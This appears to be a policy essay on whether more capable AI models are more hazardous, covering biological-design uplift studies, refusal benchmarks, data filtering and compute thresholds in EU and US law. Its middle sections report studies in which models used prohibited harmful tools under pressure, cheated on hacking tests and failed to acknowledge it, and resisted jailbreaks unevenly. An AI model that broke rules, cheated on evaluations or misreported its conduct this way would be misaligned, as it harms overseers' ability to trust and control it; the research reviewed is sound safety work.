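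Other studies compare all the available models, whatever their size. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 and concluded that general models consistently outperformed medical ones, although the medical models did well for their size. "Consistently" seems too strong, because the medical model Baichuan M3 scored 25.6%, between the general models Grok-4.1 at 28.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at only 16.1%.

A specialised model can also lose its lead when a better general model appears. In *Medmarks*, the medical model Baichuan-M2 clearly beat the older general model its developers had started from. It narrowly lost to a newer general model on one set of tests (0.552 to 0.559) but beat it on the other (0.476 to 0.413).

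Specialised training may also make a model less flexible. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialised models often did better on the types of medical image they had trained on but had difficulty with rare types. The paper suggests that large general models may be a more promising basis for medical AI than small specialised ones.

However, most of this evidence concerns language models with extra medical training, but biological design tools work directly with sequences and shapes. The 2025 review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* reports that specialised models keep a clear advantage in predicting protein structures, modelling gene activity and comparing sequences. It also notes that direct comparison is difficult because studies use different tasks and scoring methods.

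*VibeProteinBench* (2026) tested general and specialised language models on a series of protein tasks without any tools. The specialised models' results varied widely between tasks, and one scored perfectly at recognising one property of proteins but zero on another. On the hardest part of the design tasks, no model of either kind passed a computer check more than 35% of the time.

General ability therefore goes a long way in answering questions about biology, but it has not yet replaced the tools that design biological material.

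### General models that operate specialised tools

A general model can operate a specialised design tool instead of replacing it. Until recently, these tools were hard to use, which gave some protection against misuse. The Transformer journalist, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in AlphaFold's database and understood little of the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects people to ask AI agents such questions, and the agents to run the specialised tools and explain the results in plain language.

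An early test, *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, asked six leading language models to use protein design tools on a sensitive task. Three refused every part of the task. The others could find information and identify suitable tools, and sometimes ran them successfully, but they were inconsistent at planning and at using biological information.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND report by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), first tested seven models on choosing the right tool for a given job. Many scored about 80% when the question described a function, such as designing a protein. All seven did worse when they had to infer the tool from a realistic research scenario. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly every question also did noticeably worse.

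Lee and colleagues then had the models operate two tools on simple tasks. The models could complete the tasks, but most did not do so every time, and their reliability varied with the protein. Giving them more biological detail did not consistently help. Many failures came from mishandling data or from mistakes in working without supervision. Models have improved quickly at this kind of general computer work, so later models may well make fewer of these mistakes without learning any more biology.

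*Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026) gives some support to this expectation. Researchers connected language models to an established protein design program. Leading models succeeded in at least 85% of the actions they attempted, while a smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, did less well. Specialised AI was still useful, however, because no method was best at every design and the specialised models cost almost nothing to run by comparison.

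These studies tested models working alone, so they do not measure uplift. To measure it, researchers would have to give design tools to two groups of beginners and let only one group use a language model. A group that produced good designs would still have to make them work in the laboratory, where most of the Evo team's designs failed and beginners in Active Site's trial had great difficulty.

Nevertheless, combining general models with biological tools weakens Sandbrink's distinction. Suppose a design tool stays the same, but a better general model lets ten times as many people operate it. The kind of hazard has not changed, but many more people can now produce it because the general model improved. The same improvement applies to every tool the model can run, including openly released ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, has warned that general models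 and biological tools may together create greater risks than either creates alone.

### Esvelt's test with an unpublished threat

A general model might also identify a new danger by reasoning, without any design tool. Esvelt (2025) argues in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* that models gain this ability in stages as they improve. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) He tested models on a hypothetical biological threat that he had helped write a report about. He ran the test before the report came out, so the models could not have read its conclusions.

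Twelve people with graduate training in biology had an hour to predict the consequences of the threat. The ten who used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the web scored an average of about 28 out of 100, while the two who used only the web averaged about 43. An old magazine article on a related subject scored 36. The difference was not statistically significant, but Sonnet clearly did not help people find the answer, and its early mistakes misled many of its users.

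Esvelt then questioned two models himself, trying not to give them hints. Sonnet's summary scored 80. Haiku 3.5, a smaller model from the same company, scored 5 and repeated its wrong answer when he pressed it. He concluded that successive models may be able to explain a new threat first only to someone who already knows about it, then to other experts, and eventually to beginners.

The gap between 80 and 5 is large, but it comes from one expert, Esvelt, talking with two models about one threat. He knew the answer and acknowledges that he may have helped one model more than the other. Sonnet also took part in the grading. Esvelt calls the experiment a case study, and it is too small to establish that larger models generally reveal more new threats. No model in the experiment reached the later stages he describes.

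Outsiders can compare the answers in this case with the report, which is now public. But newer models may have been trained on it, so repeating the test with them would not show whether they could work out the threat themselves. A fresh test needs another unpublished threat, and Esvelt recommends running such tests under tight security. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Esvelt showed some worrying chatbot conversations to The New York Times but considered others too dangerous to share. Keeping them private may be the responsible choice, but it prevents other researchers from judging whether the ideas in them were new or would have worked.

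## Whether more capable models are more hazardous once safeguards count

More capable models generally have more hazardous knowledge, but they are not consistently more likely to share it or to break rules. Refusals lower the risk but not the hazard, because anyone who gets past them can still use the capability. Developers can also try to lower the hazard itself by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model.

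### Knowledge, willingness and usefulness

Suppose someone asks three mechanics how to disable a car's brakes. One does not know, one knows but refuses to say, and one agrees but gives instructions nobody could follow. None of them helps, but a bribe might persuade the second to explain, while the first would still not know how.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured knowledge, willingness and usefulness separately in 12 commercial models released between March 2023 and August 2026. To measure knowledge, they asked 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. They gave each question a difficulty and each model an ability, and assumed that the chance of a correct answer is

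0.25 + 0.75 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The 0.25 is the chance of guessing right among four options. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is a point higher has about an 80% chance. Only 304 of the questions concern specific hazards, and the rest test background science. Ranking the models on those 304 alone gave nearly the same order as using all the questions.

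The researchers measured willingness by having another AI system hold 298 five-round conversations with each model, pressing progressively harder for hazardous help. A judge model then gave each conversation a "defence" score from 0 to 100. They measured usefulness by putting 200 open-ended questions to each model and recording how many it left unanswered. The judge rated the answers from 0 to 100 for severity, meaning how complete, practical and original the hazardous content was.

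| Model | Correct in biology | Correct in chemistry | Defence | Questions left unanswered | Severity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.6% | 44.0% | 65.3 | 0% | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.2% | 79.5% | 96.3 | 12.0% | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78.2% | 75.7% | 89.9 | 14.0% | 73.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | 78.6% | 99.6 | 18.0% | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.8% | 71.7% | 60.2 | 1.0% | 74.3 |
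| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.6% | 74.3% | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 |

It would make no sense to add these numbers into one danger score, because they have different units and a high score means more danger for knowledge and severity but less for defence. Severity also covers only the questions a model answered, so a model that almost never helps can get the same severity score as one that always does.

Multiplying severity by the share of questions answered is more reasonable, but it doesn't account for repeated attempts. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every question and scored 69.6 on this measure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left 10.5% of the questions unanswered but gave more severe answers, and scored 69.0. The two look equally dangerous if a user asks once, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro is more dangerous if the user keeps asking, because two attempts would get an answer about 99% of the time if each attempt were independent.

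### Similar knowledge, different defences

Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical estimated knowledge, but their defence scores differed by 29.7 points. Similarly, in a small computer security trial, three models each answered at least 98.7% of the knowledge questions correctly, but their defence scores ranged from 31.6 to 61.2.

Part of the gap between Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 probably comes from the service around the model. Three of the Claude models returned an empty reply in 68% to 79% of conversation turns, which Jin and colleagues attribute to a filter that blocks replies before they reach the user. They counted these empty replies as refusals. When they excluded conversations with no visible reply, Opus 4's defence score fell from 89.9 to 72.8. A company can change such a filter at any time, and it would not protect a model whose weights anyone could download.

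A strong defence also did not make a model's answers milder when the model complied. Claude Opus 4.8 tied for the highest defence score of the 12 models and had the highest severity score. Over the 41 months, knowledge generally rose within each model family. Defence rose from 65.3 to 96.3 in the GPT family, but only from 60.2 to 73.3 in the DeepSeek family. In every family with several releases, the newest model gave more severe answers than the oldest.

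Across the 12 models, knowledge correlated at 0.56 with defence and 0.47 with severity. (A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.) With so few models, chance could explain both figures. They are some evidence that more knowledgeable models tend to have better defences, but the exceptions are too large for this tendency to be reliable.

The judge's scores are also rough. Three human experts rated a sample of 50 conversations and 50 answers, and the judge's scores were on average 23.8 points higher than theirs for defence and 18.4 points higher for severity. The judge and the experts agreed moderately well on how to rank them, so the scores are better for comparing models than for measuring how dangerous any of them is. Nobody tried to follow the answers, and Active Site's laboratory trial showed that advice that looks useful may not help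 a beginner much.

### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

Older research had already found a close link between hazardous knowledge and general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether tests labelled "safety" measure something other than safety. They gave each of dozens of models a general capability score by combining its results on 12 standard tests, including mathematics, common sense and reading. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test.

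One of those tests was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge that is related to dangerous work but not itself dangerous. General capability had a correlation of 0.88 with scores in biology, 0.81 in chemistry and 0.86 in computer security. Training compute correlated with these scores about as strongly. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

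Some of the correlation may reflect skill at taking tests. A model can score 46% on the biology questions just by choosing the longest answer, according to a later paper on filtering. One of the tests in the general score was also a medical exam. But a shared trick is unlikely to explain correlations this high in all three subjects. The results cover models available in early 2024, such as Llama 3, and compare different companies' models, so they do not isolate the effect of scale.

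Ren and colleagues found a different pattern when they tested resistance to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. More capable models tended to resist slightly less well, with correlations between capability and resistance ranging from −0.28 to −0.43. Weaker models may have looked safer partly because they could not write a harmful answer even when they did not refuse.

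A year later, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 open and closed models in seven areas of risk. The smallest had 7 billion parameters. In biology and chemistry, it tested models' knowledge and whether they refused inappropriate requests. It sorted models into a green zone for routine use, a yellow zone for use with stronger protections, and a red zone in which developers should stop.

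No model reached the red zone. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and said it would need more detailed study to reach a firmer conclusion. It also reported that newer models' safety scores were gradually falling in computer attacks, persuasion and collusion. This is evidence against assuming that safeguards improve as fast as capability, although the models are now old. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an update, reassessed five areas, which did not include biology or chemistry.

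### Models that choose forbidden shortcuts

A model can also do harm that nobody asked for, by breaking rules to finish an ordinary task. A model's propensity, meaning how readily it does harm it is capable of, therefore includes more than its response to dangerous requests.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models simulated jobs involving biology, chemistry, computer security or the model's own spread to other machines. In each job, a model could use a safe tool or a harmful one. The researchers told the model that both would complete the task, but prohibited the harmful one and explained the damage it would do. They then made the safe tool fail every time and sent the model up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about matters such as deadlines or financial losses.

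A model's score was the percentage of jobs in which it used the harmful tool at any point. The average was 18.6% without pressure and 46.9% with it. Under pressure, scores ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.0 Flash looked safe without pressure, at 3.7%, but reached 77.8% with it.

The tool's name also affected the results. When the researchers gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. When asked, models correctly said more than 99% of the time that the tool was off limits, so ignorance of the rules does not explain these results.

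Sehwag and colleagues compared propensity with general quality, which they measured using ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correlation between rating and safety was about 0.10, so they concluded that the two are largely separate. With only 12 models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The study therefore shows that a highly rated model can behave badly, but a moderate trend in either direction remains possible.

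The design was also deliberately harsh. The safe tool never worked, so a model could finish the job only by breaking the rules. To stay safe, it had to give up or keep failing. The scores measure what models do in that situation, not how often they misbehave in normal use.

### Cheating on tests

The UK's AI Security Institute recorded how often models took prohibited shortcuts in its hacking tests, a milder kind of rule-breaking. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates for five models, with 475 runs each, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The newer GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 11.4% and 12.6% of runs.

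CyberScoop reports that AISI found no relationship between capability and cheating, and that researchers suspect cheating results from how developers train and align the models. The study covered five models from two companies, too few to establish this firmly. AISI also found that models did not consistently acknowledge cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, so asking a model about its conduct is a poor substitute for observing it.

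Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs, and both Anthropic models cheated less often than all three OpenAI models. This fits the idea that a developer's training matters more than a model's capability.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were about equally good at hacking in the institute's earlier tests, but GPT-5.5 cheated about one and a half times as often. A gap of that size between two models could be due to chance. All the tests involved hacking, so the rates may differ in other kinds of work.

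### Removing hazardous knowledge from the training data

Hazardous facts appear in a small share of the training text, and developers can try to leave that text out. Hazardous knowledge therefore does not necessarily rise with general ability.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the filtering of training data on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They checked each document for terms linked to hazardous biology and kept those with few or none, about 92% of the main collection. One version of the filter removed all the other documents. In another version, used for the last stage of training, a small language model screened the other documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

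The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous subject. They did no better than chance on a version of the WMDP biology questions that prevented models from comparing the possible answers. On tests of other subjects and of common sense, they did about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The close correlation in *Safetywashing* therefore holds when developers train on whatever they can collect, and they can weaken it by filtering the data.

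Filtering was also hard to undo. The filtered models still resisted relearning the hazardous subject after further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail more than ten times sooner. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid one such method, but had no effect on the filtered models. This matters most for open-weight models, because their developers cannot prevent users from retraining them.

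O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much, and that anyone able to do some retraining could probably do more. They think a shortage of good material may be the greater obstacle. The WMDP questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to create, even though the material is fairly harmless.

### Information that arrives later

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the subject, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and access to the summaries.

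The researchers suggest that a model with a search tool may give little extra help, since a person could use the same tool directly. But in the Scale AI and SecureBio study, models helped beginners a great deal on most tasks, even though everyone could search the internet. A filtered model that can search and explain what it finds might therefore still help considerably.

Filtering training data is also better at removing knowledge than at preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns a precise scientific fact from a few documents, but needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to try to fulfil a harmful request. If they are right, filtering would do little to reduce the rule-breaking in *PropensityBench*.

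### Whether larger models can work out what is missing

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how data filtering works as models grow. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They tried both removing whole documents and removing only the medical words and phrases within them.

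Filtering was more effective on larger models. The largest model trained without the medical words and phrases predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, the largest model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. The word-level filter also reduced scores on two medical exams to about the level of guessing, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

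Rathi and Radford's filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, even though the gap between them and the unfiltered models widened. Suppose both kinds of model start with a score of 0, and each tenfold increase in computation adds 10 points for an unfiltered model and 4 for a filtered one. The gap grows from 6 points after one increase to 18 after three, but the filtered model then scores 12, which is more than the 10 the unfiltered model scored after one increase.

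Filters also miss some documents, and models can learn from those. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. If a filter catches 99% of the 10,000 documents on a subject, 100 remain, and larger models are better at learning from so few. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that leading developers increasingly filter their data, but that labelling so much data accurately is the critical difficulty. O'Brien and colleagues note that companies have not published enough detail for outsiders to judge how well their filters work.

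Even if a filter removes every hazardous document, some hazardous information can still be inferred from the harmless ones. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows mathematically that the remaining data can still support the harmful task. A model that can combine facts and follow a long argument might therefore reconstruct some of what its developers removed. Filtering should work better on facts that people can learn only by experiment than on conclusions that a good student could derive from a textbook.

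Experiments have not settled how much filtered-out knowledge a very capable model could reconstruct. The largest models in these studies had 6.9 billion parameters and were weak reasoners by the standards of 2026. *DETER* (2026), which combined filtering with training that suppresses a subject, used models with at most about 1 billion parameters and cautions that its results may not extend to larger models or to truly hazardous knowledge. Filtering is a promising way to make a model less hazardous, but developers still have to test what the finished model can work out.

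### When limited capability is the main protection

A developer can defend releasing a model with a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues discuss safety cases based on inability, in which the developer argues that the model is incapable of causing the harm in question.

One way to test whether a model lacks a harmful ability is to retrain and manipulate it in many ways. If the ability never appears, the model probably lacks it, but this evidence applies only to the model tested, not to its successors.

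A safety argument based on limited capability gets weaker with each better model, even if the models don't attempt harm more often. Suppose a model attempts something seriously harmful in one task out of 10,000 and succeeds in 1% of those attempts, or once per million tasks. If a later model attempts harm as often but succeeds half the time, it succeeds 50 times per million tasks. CyberScoop makes a similar point about cheating, which could become a bigger problem without becoming more frequent if models learn to cheat more effectively.

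To return to one success per million tasks, the developer would have to make attempts 50 times rarer, or one in 500,000 tasks. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, testers would need to run about 1.5 million realistic tasks without seeing an attempt, and the model would have to behave in the tests as it does in real use. Developers can reduce this burden with safeguards that stop an attempt before it does harm, but they need good evidence that the safeguards work against the more capable model.

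## Training compute as a legal sign of hazard

Thorough testing is expensive, so a law that requires it has to specify which models it covers. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. In doing so, they relied on the disputed assumption that a model trained with more computation is more likely to be dangerous.

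### The thresholds in law

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Act classifies models with such capabilities as posing systemic risk (ai-act-law.eu). The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

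A developer can try to show that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing such risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biological model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025 (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

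In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that also defined the most advanced models by training compute. He asked whether a law should be based on a model's cost and computation or on its actual risks. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which again used 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists legislation from California and New York among the efforts that focus on how leading developers build and release models.

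The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, last updated October 2026). The Commission can now inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). An amendment adopted in May delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but in September *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the 10²⁵ training-compute threshold as in force.

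### Estimating a model's training compute

By the rule of thumb already applied to biological models, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these go into the model's prediction and four into working out how to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 60% of the EU's threshold and 6% of the old American one. The same model would cross the EU threshold if its developer trained it on about 17 trillion tokens.

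Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that speed, 10,000 chips would take a little over three weeks to train the example model, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. Few organisations can train a model at this scale, and the company that owns the data centre would almost certainly notice.

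### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Developers can estimate it before training starts, so regulators can ask for precautions before a dangerous model exists. A cloud company can check the figure without seeing the developer's data or design. The measure is also hard to cheat, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods generally gets a less capable model. Capability tests are easier to cheat, because a developer can lower the score by making the model answer badly.

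Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that the main training run costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, assuming optimistic rental prices for chips. A high threshold therefore exempts most small companies and universities.

They accept that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each link is imperfect, and the imperfections compound. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, and each quantity depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51.

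For this reason, they want regulators to use compute to decide which models developers must report and test, and to use the test results to decide which safeguards to require. Other laws use easily measured numbers in a similar way. For example, the EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose to society, although a smaller platform could do more harm than a larger one.

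Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after the veto of SB 1047, adds that the obvious alternative, testing every model for dangerous capabilities, would hurt the small companies that critics want to protect. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, ten of them are dangerous, and nine of those ten are among the 50 that used the most compute. Regulators could find nine by testing those 50, but would have to test the other 950 to be sure of finding the tenth. If only three of the ten were among the top 50, testing only those 50 would save just as much work but miss seven dangerous models. The dispute is largely about which case is closer to the truth.

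### Hooker's case against

Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast to support a fixed compute threshold. Her best-known evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models. The average score of the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in the two years to 2024. A growing number of larger models also scored below the best small ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

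These comparisons count parameters, but training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of thumb, about twice as much as a model with 176 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have had more training compute, and some of the improvement on the leaderboard probably came from training small models for longer.

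But better methods also played a large part. Hooker cites cleaner data, training on instructions and learning from stronger models, all of which can improve a model without much extra computation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a legal article that supports thresholds, cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months.

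Hooker also objected that governments had never justified the numbers they chose. She cited the American threshold for biology, which one model had already exceeded sixfold without appearing clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. The model would then be subject to the general threshold, which was 1,000 times higher, even if it had learned just as much biology.

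Measuring training compute is also a problem. Hooker asks, for example, whether a product that combines several models should count as one model or several. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the American, European and British approaches all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Heim and Koessler propose that cloud companies check the figures, but they could do so only for training on rented machines.

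### Raising or lowering the line

A fixed compute threshold can become too low and too high at the same time. Training compute for leading models has grown about fourfold a year. If that continued for three years, a leading model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would end up with less than 2% of the compute of the newest leading models. If better algorithms also halved the compute needed every nine months, developers could match the original model's ability with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, far below a threshold of 10²⁵.

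Whether to raise or lower the compute threshold therefore depends on its purpose. It should rise with the leading models if regulators want to examine the newest abilities first, but fall as training becomes more efficient if they want to cover every model above a certain level of danger. The AI Act's wording favours raising it, even though dangerous abilities remain dangerous after newer models surpass them. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

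Political pressure has also favoured raising the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation but had not committed to doing so by April 2026, when observers expected tens of models to cross it within months.

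### Reasoning training and distillation

Since Hooker wrote, developers have put much more compute into reasoning training, which rewards a model for solving problems step by step. When the EU drafted its Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter.

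The analysis compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that was probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, though OpenAI has not published the details. Because o1-high also spent longer on each question, the extra training may not explain the whole gain. Still, Epoch AI estimates that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

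The EU already counts computation used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning. But it gives every operation the same weight, regardless of how much it improves the model. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might be ordinary, or far more capable if a large share went to reasoning training, and it would fall below the legal threshold either way.

Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". This causes a different problem, because most rules count the compute used to train the student but not the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Training a student with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If a teacher with 1 trillion parameters generated 1 trillion of those tokens, that would add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which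 the EU does count. The total would still be less than a quarter of the EU threshold, even if the teacher's own training had taken more than ten times the threshold.

A compute threshold is still useful despite distillation, because someone has to train the teacher model first. If the teacher is above the threshold, regulators can test it and learn about a dangerous ability before student models inherit it. Transformer defends thresholds as a way to notice when dangerous abilities first appear. Thresholds are much less useful for tracking how those abilities spread to smaller models, especially if the teacher came from another country or its developer never released it.

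### Computation at the time of use

A model can also become more capable after training ends. In the example with 100 billion parameters, writing each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A user who requests 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each uses about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or one three-millionth of the training compute. A model that rarely solves a problem can be almost certain to solve it at least once in that many attempts, though this helps only if the user can recognise the successful answer.

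Goemans and colleagues call this an "inference gain", one of several improvements that do not come from the underlying model. They cite a 4-billion-parameter model that matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by generating and combining many solutions. A "systems gain" comes from tools and software around a model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for example, is a language model equipped with a debugger and a code browser, and was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. An "asset gain" comes from something the developer does not have, such as a government's secret data. In one estimate they cite, specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

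*Beyond Training* finds that the EU's AI Act, the old American executive order and Britain's emerging approach all leave out computation at the time of use. Lawmakers cannot simply add it to the training total, because a developer does not know before release how much of it each user will use.

Heim and Koessler anticipated part of this problem. They cited an estimate that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and suggested setting the threshold lower to leave a margin. For the example model, that increase would be equivalent to training with 3 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The whole range is above the EU threshold, and its upper end is above the old American one. They doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations of growth in compute, partly because some of them work better on larger models. The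 large gains from reasoning training make this less safe to assume than it was in 2024.

### Two separate criticisms

Critics of compute thresholds sometimes merge the claim that compute is a poor measure of capability with the claim that capability is a poor measure of hazard. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the other.

| Evidence | Is compute a poor measure of capability? | Is capability a poor measure of hazard? |
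|---|---|---|
| Small models overtake larger ones on general tests | Yes, if they also used less compute | No |
| Reasoning training, distillation and tools bring large gains for little compute | Yes | No |
| Filtering removes hazardous knowledge but leaves general ability intact | No | Yes |
| A specialised biological model can design a virus but cannot hold a conversation | No | Yes, for general capability |

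Hooker's evidence mostly concerns compute and capability. When she writes that small models are "rapidly becoming more performant and riskier", she assumes that a more capable model can do more harm. Defenders of the averaging argument reject this assumption, so they cannot use her leaderboard results as support. If she is right, regulators should worry about more models, including many below the threshold.

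She also says that larger models produce more toxic text and are more likely to leak memorised private information. She objects that these problems appear far below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the legal thresholds are too high to cover them.

In another of her examples, two models trained with the same compute count equally under a threshold, even if only one has had safety training. But safety training lowers the risk, not the hazard, so a regulator who wants to know what could go wrong if the safeguards failed has reason to test both.

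*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model should need both high-impact capabilities and systemic risk before the AI Act's stricter rules apply, because the Act defines the two in separate clauses. On this reading, a model would not qualify just by leading the field in translation and general conversation. Heim and Koessler agree that capability alone does not determine risk, but they conclude that regulators should keep using a compute threshold and test the models that cross it.

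### Proposed alternatives

Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts each year. She compares this with the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60% of median income and so moves as incomes change. Regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of models on an index that combined compute with tests of general ability and of specific dangers, and they could rank specialised models separately. The method would keep regulators focused on current models, but a percentile shows only how models rank against each other. If 200 models came out each year, regulators would examine 10 to 20 of them whether none were dangerous or 50 were. Her index would also require testing many models before ranking them, an expense that a compute threshold avoids.

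A law can also combine several triggers. Some versions of SB 1047 covered models that passed a compute threshold, cost more than a certain amount or had abilities similar to those of models above the threshold. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge", but it would cover a distilled model that matched its teacher, as long as somebody tested it.

Epoch AI thinks training compute may still be useful for choosing which models to examine, since the most advanced abilities will probably keep appearing where developers spend the most. It recommends research on better measures, more testing, and rules for particular applications or whole companies. Caputo wants regulators to also monitor data, algorithmic advances and the computation used when models are run.

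Goemans and colleagues would still test models before release, but they would measure what a person with a given budget could get from a model in a given time. Testers now try to find the most a model can do, which gets harder as users invent new tools for it. Under the proposal, testers can try to measure directly what a criminal with $1,000 and a week could get from the model, and repeat the test when prices fall or better tools appear.

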